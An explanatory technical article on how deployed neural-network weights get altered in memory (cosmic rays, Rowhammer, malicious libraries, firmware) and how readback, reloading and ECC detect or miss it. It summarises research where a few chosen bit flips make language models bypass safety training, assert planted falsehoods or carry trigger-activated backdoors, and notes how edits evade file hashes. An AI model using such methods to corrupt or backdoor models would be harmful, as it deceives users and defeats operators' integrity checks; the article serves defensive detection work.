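# Detecting weight tampering in deployed neural networks through model readback and parameter reloading

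## How a deployed network's weights are stored and altered

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets their values. To deploy the network on a server, phone or car, an operator loads the weights from a file into memory and leaves them unchanged while the network processes inputs. A hardware fault or an attacker can change this copy in memory, called the working copy, while the file on disk stays intact. Later computations then use the wrong numbers. The two basic methods for dealing with this are readback and reloading. Readback means reading the working copy from memory and comparing it with trusted reference data recorded before deployment. Reloading means overwriting all or part of the working copy from a trusted source. How much either method helps depends on what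 altered the weights and where they are stored in the machine.

In October 2026, *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026), an article for the security company Stealthium, demonstrated the problem on a small scale. Stojaczyk and Tinoco took a small transformer (the kind of network behind chatbots) that could answer a handful of questions, and ran it from a weight file on disk. They asked it the same question twice, with the same command, and the two answers differed in meaning, not just in wording as a chatbot's answers often do. The file had not changed between the runs, but a malicious software library, which the program had imported along with its ordinary ones, had altered one weight matrix in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). The edit opened no file and started no new process, so a security tool that watches files and processes would not detect it.

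Stealthium sells monitoring for this kind of tampering, and the case involved the company's own library and a toy network. The case is evidence that such an edit can work, but it provides no evidence of how often people make one. However, a hash of the weight file would have matched before, during and after the wrong answer, and the same would be true for a large network.

The edit uses Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a technique from 2022. ROME multiplies a column of numbers u by a row of numbers vᵀ and adds the result to a weight matrix W, giving W + uvᵀ. The weight in row i and column j therefore changes by uᵢvⱼ. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 8,192 numbers are enough to describe a change to nearly 17 million weights, most of which change very little. A hardware fault usually changes only one weight, sometimes by an enormous amount.

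### From the file to the chip

A language model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each is stored in a 16-gigabyte file, with each weight at a fixed place in the file. When the operator starts the model, a loading program reads the weights from disk into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to the server's main processor. The program may convert them to another number format or rearrange them to suit the hardware. It then sends them over a fast link to the accelerator, usually a GPU, which has its own memory. Software often then frees the copy in host memory.

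During a computation, the GPU fetches each weight from its own memory, through one or more caches (small, fast stores on the chip), into the circuits that do the multiplying. Even a large GPU's caches hold at most a few hundred megabytes, so a 16-gigabyte model does not fit in them. The GPU therefore has to fetch nearly every weight again for each pass through the network, and a chatbot typically makes one pass for each word or piece of a word in its answer.

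The copy in accelerator memory therefore matters most. A wrong value there affects the next pass and every pass after it. A wrong value in a cache affects the output only until the chip discards that entry, which happens quickly with a model of this size, and then fetches the correct value again. The file and any leftover copy in host memory don't affect the output until somebody loads the model again.

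Other set-ups keep the working copy elsewhere. A model that runs on the main processor reads its weights from host memory. Some programs map the weight file instead of copying it. The operating system then caches pieces of the file in memory, and the network uses this cache as its working copy, which can be corrupted while the file on disk stays intact. A very small network in a sensor may fit entirely into on-chip memory. A busy service runs many replicas of the same model, each with its own working copy. A change to one copy affects only the requests that replica handles, so a problem that a user reports may be impossible to reproduce on another replica.

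In an October 2026 report, the firmware and hardware security firm Eclypsium described an "integrity gap between the trusted artifact that was loaded and the runtime state", as quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026). Verification normally happens before or during loading, and a component with enough privileges can alter the state afterwards. According to the firm, that state includes the weights, adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for some purpose) and system prompts (standing instructions that an operator puts in front of every conversation). Reading back only the main weights therefore checks only part of what determines the model's answers.

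### What one bit is worth

A bit flip changes a 0 stored in memory to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. The harm depends heavily on which bit flips, because bits have place values, as decimal digits do.

A signed 8-bit integer has eight bits, worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is stored as 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, which is 4, a change of 1. Flipping the top bit instead gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5, or −123, a change of 128.

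Trained weights are mostly small fractions, so an integer format needs a scale factor, and each weight equals its stored integer multiplied by that scale. With a scale of 0.01, a stored 5 represents 0.05, and the two flips just described change it to 0.04 and −1.23, respectively. A separate scale for every weight would cancel the memory savings, so all the weights in a matrix, a row, or a short block share one. A common 8-bit format for running language models on ordinary computers uses one scale for each block of 32 weights, so a flip in the scale rescales all 32.

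The scale factor itself is often a 16-bit floating-point number, and many networks keep all their weights in that form. The usual version, FP16, divides its 16 bits into a sign bit s, five exponent bits that spell a number e, and ten fraction bits that spell a number f. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent e of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. Flipping the lowest fraction bit gives about 0.5005, a change unlikely to noticeably affect any network's output. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 01110 into 11110, which is 30, and changes the value to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The same flip applied to a weight of exactly 1 produces infinity, because the format reserves the exponent 11111 for infinity and "not a number". Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the fraction, so flipping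 the top exponent bit of 0.5 causes an even larger jump.

| Stored form | Value before | Bit that flips | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed 8-bit integer | 5 | lowest | 4 |
| Signed 8-bit integer | 5 | top | −123 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | sign | −0.5 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
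| FP16 scale for a block of 32 integers | 0.01 | top exponent bit | about 655, for all 32 weights |

Integer formats limit how large a bit flip can make a weight. A signed 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127, and designers usually choose the scale so that the largest genuine weight in the group lands near the end of that range. A flip can therefore make a small weight large, but hardly larger than the group's largest genuine weight. In a floating-point format, a flip can make a weight far larger than any genuine one. A single weight of 32,768 among thousands of fractions dominates the sum to which it contributes, and the next layers pass the distortion on. An infinity can be worse, since later operations easily turn it into "not a number", and any sum that includes "not a number" is also "not a number".

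### Transient, persistent and permanent faults

Some bit flips do not change the working copy of the weights. A transient fault is an error in one computation or one read, such as a wrong product after a particle strikes an arithmetic circuit. It leaves the stored weights unchanged, so running the same input again gives the right output, and readback afterwards does not detect the fault.

A persistent fault is a wrong value in the working copy that affects every later use until something overwrites it. Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, helps preserve such faults. It stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor, and because the charge leaks away, the hardware refreshes every cell many times a second by reading its value and writing it back at full strength. If a cell has already changed from 1 to 0, the refresh writes back the 0. The edit in Stealthium's demonstration was also persistent,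 although no hardware had failed.

A permanent fault is a hardware defect that overwriting does not fix, such as a memory cell stuck at one value. A cell stuck at 0 does no harm while the bit stored there should be 0. An update, or a restart that places the weights at different addresses, may put a bit that should be 1 in that cell, so a fault that has existed for months first causes an error that day. A restart can also move the weights off the bad cell, leading the operator to conclude wrongly that reloading fixed the problem.

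An operator can't tell from one wrong output whether a fault is transient, persistent or permanent. Running the same input again rules out most transient faults. Reloading the weights to the same addresses and reading them back again distinguishes persistent faults from permanent ones, provided that whatever caused the first error is no longer active.

### Radiation, wear and Rowhammer

Some persistent faults occur without an attacker. A neutron from a cosmic-ray shower, or an alpha particle from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging, can disturb enough charge to flip a memory cell. As memory ages, a cell may also begin to lose its charge before the next refresh. These faults occur more or less anywhere in memory, regardless of what the bits represent.

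Rowhammer is a disturbance effect in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. Each access slightly disturbs the adjacent cells, and enough accesses between two refreshes can drain a weak cell until it reads incorrectly. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces deliberate memory faults to 1997 experiments on smart cards, which required physical access to the card. In 2014, Kim and colleagues showed systematically that a program could flip bits in DRAM merely by accessing memory. Shared computers rely on memory protection to control which addresses each program may write to, but it doesn't control which rows are adjacent on the chip, so a program that accesses only its own memory can still change another program's data.

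For about a decade, published attacks targeted CPU memory. In 2025, Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar at the University of Toronto extended them to GPUs with GPUHammer, which targeted Nvidia's A6000, a professional graphics card. They said a successful attack could cause "catastrophic brain damage" to a model (University of Toronto, *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*). *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and Eclypsium gives a compatible figure of below 1%. An accuracy of 0.1% is what blind guessing achieves with a thousand categories, a common number for image classifiers in such tests. So large a loss from one bit suggests that the flip was in an exponent bit rather than a fraction bit.

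GPUBreach, in 2026, used bit flips in GPU memory to corrupt page tables rather than weights. Page tables determine which program may reach which part of memory, so corrupting them gave an unprivileged program access to data that belonged to others. For anyone who guards a model, this is more worrying than GPUHammer, which could change only bits in weak memory cells. A program with general write access can set any weight to any value, and can make many small changes instead of one large one. Many servers have memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct some flips, which gives limited protection against attacks that begin with a flip.

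### Software and firmware that can write to memory

An attacker who can write to memory directly does not need Rowhammer. The most direct route is through code inside the program that runs the model. Most such programs use Python and import dozens of outside packages, each of which runs with the program's permissions and can therefore change weights on the GPU. Stojaczyk and Tinoco list several compromises of this supply chain. Malicious versions of the package lightning in April 2026 and a compromise of LiteLLM the month before both ran code that stole credentials. Some model files can also run code when opened, though newer formats such as safetensors avoid this. The payloads in these cases sought passwords and remote access and did not alter the weights, but hostile code has repeatedly gained the same access that Stealthium's library used to make its edit. A bug can have the same effect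 if it makes a program write past the end of its own data and into the weights.

The operating system, the graphics drivers and several small processors that run their own software sit below the program and have access to memory. One of these processors is the baseboard management controller, which administrators use to start, stop and repair a server remotely. Another is the data processing unit, a card that takes over network and storage work from the main processor. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), a report on Eclypsium's research, describes the host machine, with its operating system and drivers, as the easiest target among these layers.

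Eclypsium published that research on 29 October 2026, and Lyngaas (2026) reported it for CNN the same day in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Nvidia was a partner in the work, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), and the demonstration ran on an Nvidia platform. The researchers remotely altered a model's weights on a running machine. Two results became public. In one, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home rather than seek immediate care. The attack took less than a minute and users would have noticed nothing, according to 何 (2026) in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

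*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that an attacker with access to the data processing unit or the management controller can read and change code and data in the machine's memory if certain security settings are off. Eclypsium says the scenario could also affect hardware not made by Nvidia. It briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Two independent hardware-security experts examined the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible.

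Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protections on memory access effectively block this route, 何 reports. According to Kalaycı, Eclypsium answered that such controls work only as well as operators configure and use them. The two positions are compatible, since Eclypsium's own attack required the protections to be off. They differ over how many data centres run with the protections on, which a demonstration cannot establish.

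Eclypsium has a product to sell here as well, and two striking answers show that targeted changes are possible but not how reliably they work. The firm also warns, in a part of its report that Geller quotes, that a subtle change could lead a model that writes software to weaken security checks or choose an unsafe component. This is plausible, but it is a forecast and calls for the same caution. Malicious firmware could also make repair harder. In Eclypsium's 2019 Cloudborne findings, malicious code in a management controller stayed on a server when one cloud customer replaced another, and it survived a reinstallation of the operating system. If similar code were altering weights, reloading them would give the operator a correct copy only until the next alteration.

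### How few changes suffice

In 2019 Rakin, He and Fan published the result that made bit flips in neural networks a research subject of its own. They attacked ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million weights, stored as 8-bit integers, or about 93 million bits in total. Their method, progressive bit search, repeatedly found and made the most damaging flip, taking into account the flips already made. After 13 flips, the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, fell from just under 70% to below 0.2%. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Because 8-bit integers have a fixed range, none of the 13 flips could produce an extremely large weight.

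Later work damaged language models by flipping a single bit. Yan and colleagues searched versions of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and chose 15 bits, five for each of three kinds of damage: factual errors, weaker reasoning and harmful content. They flipped these one at a time and compared the results with those of 15 random bits. Mean accuracy was 5.2% with the bits chosen for harmful content and 57.3% with the random bits. With the harmful-content bits, 91.2% of the samples got past the model's safety training and contained harmful material. After one flip, the model answered ordinary questions by saying that humans should be exterminated. Smaller models were more susceptible than larger ones.

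The team then carried out the attack on a running machine, where a program flipped one chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0%. The paper calls this a remote attack, but although the attacker was elsewhere, the program that caused the flip had to be running on the victim's computer already. The 91.2% figure describes the worst bits that a determined search could find. The search selected them partly for their success in producing harmful answers to a set of trigger questions, and a panel of three software agents judged the degraded outputs.

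In the same experiments, flips in the weight file's header and metadata, which tell a program how to read the rest of the file, reduced accuracy to zero. The rate of every kind of faulty or harmful answer was also zero, as would happen if the model did not run at all. An operator would notice that immediately. Flips in the weights themselves are the dangerous ones, because the model keeps running and producing fluent text.

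Cosmic rays flip bits at random, so random flips are a better guide to their effects than deliberately chosen ones. When Yan and colleagues flipped 15 random bits for comparison, they saw only isolated fluctuations in performance. But 15 is a small sample. In a model stored in FP16, a random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit of a weight, so a set of 15 has about a 38% chance of including no such flip. Mild flips also make tampering hard to detect from the model's behaviour, because they change the weights but barely affect the outputs.

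## The traces an altered weight leaves in memory and in outputs

A fault in a weight persists because a server usually loads a model's weights once, answers requests from that copy for days or weeks, and never writes to those addresses again. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of Rowhammer attacks on running networks, therefore treats the bit flips as a one-time step for the attacker, since they last for the whole session and corrupt every later inference (one run of the network on an input). This persistence also makes the change detectable, because an operator can read the wrong value from memory at any time, and rerunning the same input will use that value again.

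An altered weight is used in every request, though it doesn't necessarily spoil every answer. The same memory also holds the key-value cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for the text so far while a language model writes an answer. Requests that begin with the same text can share parts of this cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points out that a flipped bit in a shared part affects only the requests that share it.

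### Where the most damaging flips occur

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) examined which bits are picked by progressive bit search, the method that had ruined ResNet-18 with 13 flips. They ran the search 100 times on each of two image classifiers with 8-bit integer weights, flipping ten bits per run. The classifiers were ResNet-18 and the much smaller ResNet-20, which sorts pictures into ten categories. On average, ten flips cut ResNet-20's accuracy from above 90% to 18.01%, and ResNet-18's from around 70% to 0.18%.

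All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 hit the top bit of a weight, as did 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. Most of the altered weights had been small, with stored values between −32 and 32. This was true for 844 of the flips in ResNet-20 and for 936 of the 979 ResNet-18 flips that the paper sorts by size. Flipping the top bit of a weight near zero moves it close to one end of the 8-bit range.

Most flips also changed the top bit from 1 to 0, with 666 in ResNet-20 and 897 in ResNet-18. Such a flip turns a negative weight into a large positive one.

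The flips were scattered. When Li and colleagues divided the weights into groups, small groups rarely contained more than one flip, though the share with several rose quickly as the groups grew. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) found that the most damaging bits lie mostly in the first and last few layers. The two findings are compatible because a single layer can contain many groups. The hardware also spreads flips out. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reports that Rowhammer could flip only about 0.036% of the cells in one tested memory module, and concludes that an attacker can realistically choose about one flip per 4-kilobyte page.

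These regularities help a designer decide where to put a low-overhead check, and RADAR's checks rely on them. But they describe one search method, which could pick the most damaging bit each time. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) allowed only flips that kept each weight within its layer's existing range, and still changed a language model's answers. Even a stored value of 97 among many small ones may be genuine. An operator who reads the memory without a reference can therefore notice strange values but can't tell which are wrong, and will overlook any wrong value that looks ordinary.

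### Why the file on disk stays the same

Yao and colleagues attacked 12 image and speech classifiers that ran from a server's host memory. Flipping between 2 and 24 chosen bits reduced each classifier's accuracy to about the level of guessing or below. The attacking program had permission only to read the weight file, but it altered the copy of the file in memory. Such changes generally do not survive a reboot.

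Tol and colleagues explain that the change does not reach the disk because of how the operating system caches files. When a program opens a file, the operating system reads it into memory in pages and keeps them there after the program closes the file. If a program writes to one of these pages, the operating system marks it as "dirty" and later copies it to disk. A Rowhammer flip changes the page in hardware, without a write, so the page stays marked as "clean" and the operating system does not copy it back. The next program to open the file receives the altered page. Once the operating system drops the page from memory, the only remaining evidence is any wrong outputs that somebody recorded.

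The exception is when a program later writes elsewhere on the same page, because the operating system then copies the whole page to disk, including the flipped bit. This should seldom happen, since programs rarely write to a finished weight file.

A software bug can have the same effect. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux versions released since 2017. It let an ordinary user write four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any file they could read, and the system did not mark the page as dirty. The published demonstration altered a system program to gain administrator rights, but the same flaw could be used to alter a readable weight file, where four bytes hold two 16-bit weights.

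According to the CERT Coordination Center, this kind of corruption can get past checksums and file integrity checks. A check made before the change, or one that reads the disk directly, would miss it. But a program that reads the file in the ordinary way receives the cached pages, so it would hash the altered data and report a mismatch. A mismatch that disappears after a reboot suggests that the cached copy was altered and the disk was not. If the network runs from GPU memory, neither way of reading the file examines the working copy.

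### One altered weight in a small layer

Each output of a network layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If the weight that connects input j to output i changes by δ, output i changes by δ times the value of input j, and the layer's other outputs stay the same.

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs:

output 1 = 0.20x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.60x₃

output 2 = 0.30x₁ + 0.40x₂ + 0.10x₃

The layer then replaces any negative sum with zero, a step called ReLU, and the network chooses the category with the larger output. The weights are 8-bit integers with a scale of 0.01, so −0.05 is stored as −5, or 11111011 in binary. If the top bit flips, the stored value becomes 01111011, or 123, and the weight becomes 1.23, a change δ of 1.28.

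| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Output 1 before | Output 1 after | Output 2 | Category before | Category after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.10 | 2.66 | 1.10 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.83 | 1.80 | 2 | 2 |

Only the input (1, 2, 0) gets a different category. With (1, 0, 0), the altered weight is multiplied by zero. With (1, 1, 3), the sum behind output 1 rises from −1.65 to −0.37, but ReLU turns both values into zero. With (4, 1, 2), output 1 does change, but it stays below output 2, so the category is the same. Somebody who compared only the chosen categories would miss this change, which is visible in the raw outputs.

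The example also suggests why the search tended to select flips that make a weight large and positive. ReLU does not limit how far an output can rise, but it sets negative values to zero, so if the weight had fallen by 1.28 instead, output 1 could have dropped only to zero.

In a full network, the next layer uses output 1 in many or all of its own sums, so the error can spread from one number to nearly all of them. A language model also feeds each word it produces back in as input, so one wrong word can cause errors in the rest of the answer. Yet most flips in integer weights have no noticeable effect. In early tests by Yao and colleagues, a single flip in 8-bit weights caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time. They were also surprised to find that adding flips to a carefully chosen set reduced the damage.

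### The parameter vulnerability factor

Meta introduced the parameter vulnerability factor (PVF), the probability that a corruption in a given weight or group of weights will make the model's output incorrect. Engineers decide what counts as incorrect for the task, then estimate the PVF by injecting many faults, running the model and counting the incorrect outputs.

Meta measured three parts of DLRM, an open-source recommendation model. With one random flip per inference, the layers nearest the output had a PVF of 0.4%, or four incorrect outputs in every thousand. With 128 flips, the PVF was 40% for those layers and 10% for the layers nearest the input, and some values became "not a number". Meta attributes the lower PVF near the input to masking, because an error that starts early passes through more layers that may mask it. The PVF was also relatively low for the embedding tables, which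 are long lists whose entries represent things such as products. The model looks up only the entries required for each input, so a wrong entry has no effect until an input requires it.

The rise from 0.4% to 40% is about what we would expect if the flips acted independently. If each flip has a 0.4% chance of spoiling the output, the probability that at least one of 128 flips does so is 1 − 0.996¹²⁸, or about 40%. Random flips in these layers apparently rarely combine to cause harm that none of them would cause alone.

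PVF is an average, so it doesn't show how the errors from persistent faults are distributed across flips. A PVF of 0.4% could mean that one flip in 250 spoils every output and the rest do nothing, or that every flip spoils one output in 250. In the first case, a single test would expose a harmful flip, while in the second, an operator might need hundreds of tests to see any error. Real models probably lie somewhere between, and measuring where would require keeping each flip in place while running many inputs.

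### Patterns in the outputs

The most obvious sign of an altered weight is an invalid value (infinity or "not a number") in the model's results. Software can test for these values with little computation, and no correct run should end with one. Guo and colleagues avoided flipping the top exponent bit because the resulting values can stop the program with an error, which would have exposed the attack.

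Garbled text is almost as easy to notice. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of language models and sorted the bad answers into four types:

- **Token corruption:** nonsensical or endlessly repeated fragments.
- **Language drift:** grammatical text that mixes languages, such as English and Chinese.
- **Logical corruption:** coherent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops.
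- **Premature termination:** an answer that stops before the reasoning is complete.

The experiments varied the proportion of flipped bits from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, with ten repetitions at each setting. On competition mathematics, logical corruption dominated at the lowest rates, language drift and premature termination appeared as the rate rose, and token corruption dominated at the highest rates. The change was abrupt on programming tasks, where logical corruption dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and every bad answer above that rate was token corruption. In a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, 10⁻⁹ amounts to about 128 flips.

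At a rate of 10⁻¹², the same model would contain 0.13 bit flips on average, so most copies would contain none. These models also make mistakes on hard problems even with intact weights, so some of what the study counts as logical corruption at the lowest rates is probably ordinary error. Operators would also struggle to tell the two apart, because a flawed derivation from an altered model looks like one from an intact model.

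The number of flips does not determine which pattern appears either. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on reading comprehension, mathematics and general knowledge after an earlier attack flipped one chosen bit.

A general loss of accuracy is harder to see because someone has to know the right answers, though sometimes it is visible in the outputs alone. Yao and colleagues found that their flips made classifiers put nearly all inputs in a single category rather than guess at random. In one test, 18 flips sent 99.63% of the test pictures to a category the team had chosen in advance. An operator who counts how often each category comes up would notice this without knowing what any picture shows.

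Some altered models fail only on certain inputs. Tol and colleagues flipped 10 of the 2.2 million bits in a ResNet-20, which reduced its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 91.78% to 89.04%. But when they added a small pattern to a picture, the network assigned it to the attackers' chosen category 92.67% of the time. Hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off is called a backdoor. A small test set of ordinary pictures could easily miss the drop in accuracy of under three percentage points. The backdoor was harder to hide in the larger ResNet-50, which needed 1,475 flips and lost about seven percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

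Fluent but wrong answers give a user the least warning. Guo and colleagues used four flips to make the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese language model, name William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. The altered model still scored 76% on reading comprehension and 81% on school mathematics. Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, but the model scored only 48% on general-knowledge questions. It scored 68% on them after a different attack with 50 flips, so the intact model presumably does at least as well. The other two models they tested had similar gaps, of 25 and 19 points. An operator who tested general knowledge would have had a good chance of noticing the tampering.

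Plausible falsehoods also took fewer flips to plant than implausible ones and did less damage to the model's other abilities. The model already considered Harrison and Chimborazo fairly likely answers. Making the 16-bit version answer with two unrelated names, "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", took 32 flips, and accuracy fell to 52% on reading comprehension and 32% on general knowledge.

### Single flips in language and vision-language models

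*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) systematically examines how a single bit flip affects many answers at once. The study covers three language models, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each vision-language model contains one of the three language models.

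Wang and colleagues applied five published methods for finding damaging bits to each language model and kept the top 64 bits from each method. They flipped one bit at a time, restoring the original weights before the next flip. For each flip, they converted the affected weight matrix to 8-bit integers, changed the bit and converted the matrix back to a 16-bit format. The language models answered 1,140 multiple-choice questions, and the vision-language models answered 300 open questions about images. For the vision-language models, they flipped bits at the same positions as in the original language model instead of searching again.

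The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, that reduce a model's accuracy by at least half. Ranges cover the three vision-language models in each family. PBS stands for progressive bit search.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Its vision versions | Gemma-2-2B | Its vision versions | Mistral-7B | Its vision versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-DNL | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9–12 |
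| GDF | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62–63 |
| PBS | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 44 | 33–46 |

Bit positions that damage a public language model when flipped often also damage models built from it, even after further training has changed the weights. The models differ widely in how fragile they are. In Gemma-2, only progressive bit search found bits that did serious harm. The team suspects that unusually large internal values in the other two models partly explain the difference, but has not tested this.

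The AB flips badly damaged Llama-2, although the AB row makes it seem to withstand flips that ruin its vision versions. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.43 to at least 1,000 for 61 of the 64 AB bits. The scoring explains much of the apparent resistance. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, and intact Llama-2 scored only 47.1%, so a model reduced to guessing loses 47% of its accuracy and stays just under the threshold. Mistral started at 64.1%, so it loses 61% when it is reduced to guessing. The image questions have no set options, so guessing scores almost zero on them.

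Wang and colleagues also counted how often a model began its answers in the same way. The dominant output was often a line break, a blank or the letter A. For at least 14 of the progressive-search bits in Llama-2, the model gave the same answer to more than half of the questions, although accuracy fell by less than a tenth. With Mistral, at least 31 such bits halved the accuracy without any single answer becoming dominant. Accuracy and the distribution of answers can each reveal damage that the other misses, so an operator has reason to track both.

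All the bit flips were simulated, and using a single scale factor for each weight matrix probably made them more harmful. The scale was set by the matrix's largest weight, so flipping the top bit of any weight changed it by about the size of that largest weight. Formats that use one scale for each block of 32 weights would usually keep the change smaller.

### From a wrong output to the kind of fault

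A suspicious answer alone is weak evidence of an altered weight, because transient faults in the GPU's computation can also produce abnormal output. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), researchers injected such faults while language models ran. One fault made 21.7% of runs abnormal on average, and eight made 85.6% abnormal. An operator can usually distinguish a transient fault from an altered weight by repeating the input, running it on another machine, reloading the weights and repeating the input again.

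The comparison works only if a healthy model would give the same answer each time. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of how errors spread through language models, describes their inference as inherently non-deterministic. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so the operator should make the model take the most probable word every time. Small differences can remain because a GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, and the resulting rounding differences can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Running the input alone several times helps, as does comparing the model's numerical scores as well as its words. The repeats must also go to the same replica, and the operator should clear the key-value cache first, because a corrupted cache entry could reproduce the error and look like a bad weight.

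| Repeated on the same machine | On another machine | After reloading the first machine | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Not needed | Not needed | A transient fault, a corrupted cache entry or random variation |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not needed | The model's own mistake, a bad weight file or faulty software on both machines |
| Wrong | Right | Right | A persistent fault in the first machine's working copy |
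| Wrong | Right | Wrong | A permanent fault, a reload from an altered copy or a cause that is still active |
| Wrong | Right | Right at first, wrong later | A cause that is still active, or a defective cell that is in use again |

The other machine should have the same type of hardware and software, and should have loaded its own weights from a file the operator has verified. If it copied them from the first machine's memory, it may have copied the fault too. An attacker who reached both machines could also have altered both in the same way, so matching wrong answers do not rule out tampering.

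If the bad value is in the operating system's cached copy of the file, restarting the program will load it again. The error will then look like a hardware defect until a reboot clears it. If readback after reloading shows that the weights match the reference and the answer is still wrong, the weights are not the cause, and the operator should suspect the arithmetic circuits or the software.

The operator should save a copy of the weights from memory before reloading them, because reloading destroys the evidence. A single changed top bit in one weight suggests a bit flip. Small changes across a whole matrix, like those from the ROME edit in Stealthium's demonstration, suggest a change made by software that had permission to write to that memory.

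## What memory hardware detects by itself

Many servers and accelerators check their own memory for errors. These checks correct most stray bit flips before the network can use a wrong value, and they keep a count of errors that can warn an operator of trouble. But they test only whether the stored bits still match what the hardware last wrote, so they don't detect when the hardware was given the wrong weights to write.

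### How an error-correcting code works

When hardware with error-correcting code (ECC) writes data to memory, it computes a few check bits from the data and stores them alongside it. When it reads the data, it tests whether the check bits still match. The common form of ECC, called SECDED (single-error correction and double-error detection), corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two.

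A block of eight bits is enough to show how it works. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data, and the other four hold check bits. The hardware sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- **Check A, value 1:** positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- **Check B, value 2:** positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- **Check C, value 4:** positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- **Check D:** all eight positions

The values of A, B and C give the location of a single flip. Position 5, for example, belongs to A and C, so a flip there makes those two checks fail, and 1 + 4 = 5. Check D shows whether the number of flips is odd or even. The data 1011 gives the stored block 01100110, and flips then have these effects:

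| Positions that flip | Block in memory | Failed checks | What the hardware does | Data it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Nothing | 1011 |
| 5 | 01101110 | A, C and D | Flips bit 5 back | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | A and B | Reports an uncorrectable error | No reliable data |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 01101000 | C and D | Flips bit 4 and reports a corrected error | 1100 |
| 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 01111000 | None | Nothing | 1100 |

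With two flips, A and B fail but D passes, so the hardware detects an error. It can't repair the block, because flips at positions 1 and 2, or at 4 and 7, would make the same checks fail. Three flips produce the same pattern as a single flip at position 4. The hardware therefore changes a correct bit, delivers the wrong data and records a successful repair. Four flips can turn one valid block into another, which passes every check.

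Longer blocks need proportionally fewer check bits. Server memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. In a block of that size, about 56% of random triple flips look like a single flip somewhere else, and the hardware reports the rest as uncorrectable.

### What ECC does not cover

Memory hardware with error-correcting code (ECC) computes new check bits every time it writes. If a program overwrites a weight with a wrong value, the new check bits match that value and ECC detects no error, so it would have missed the edit in Stealthium's demonstration. ECC also does not detect a bad weight file or a software bug that writes to the wrong address.

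Caches and other on-chip memory often have weaker protection. According to Nvidia (2023), some of these structures in its GPUs have SECDED codes, while others have only parity. Parity is a single check bit that works like check D alone, so it detects one flip but can't locate it, and it misses two flips. Nvidia expects background radiation to cause a few such errors in healthy chips.

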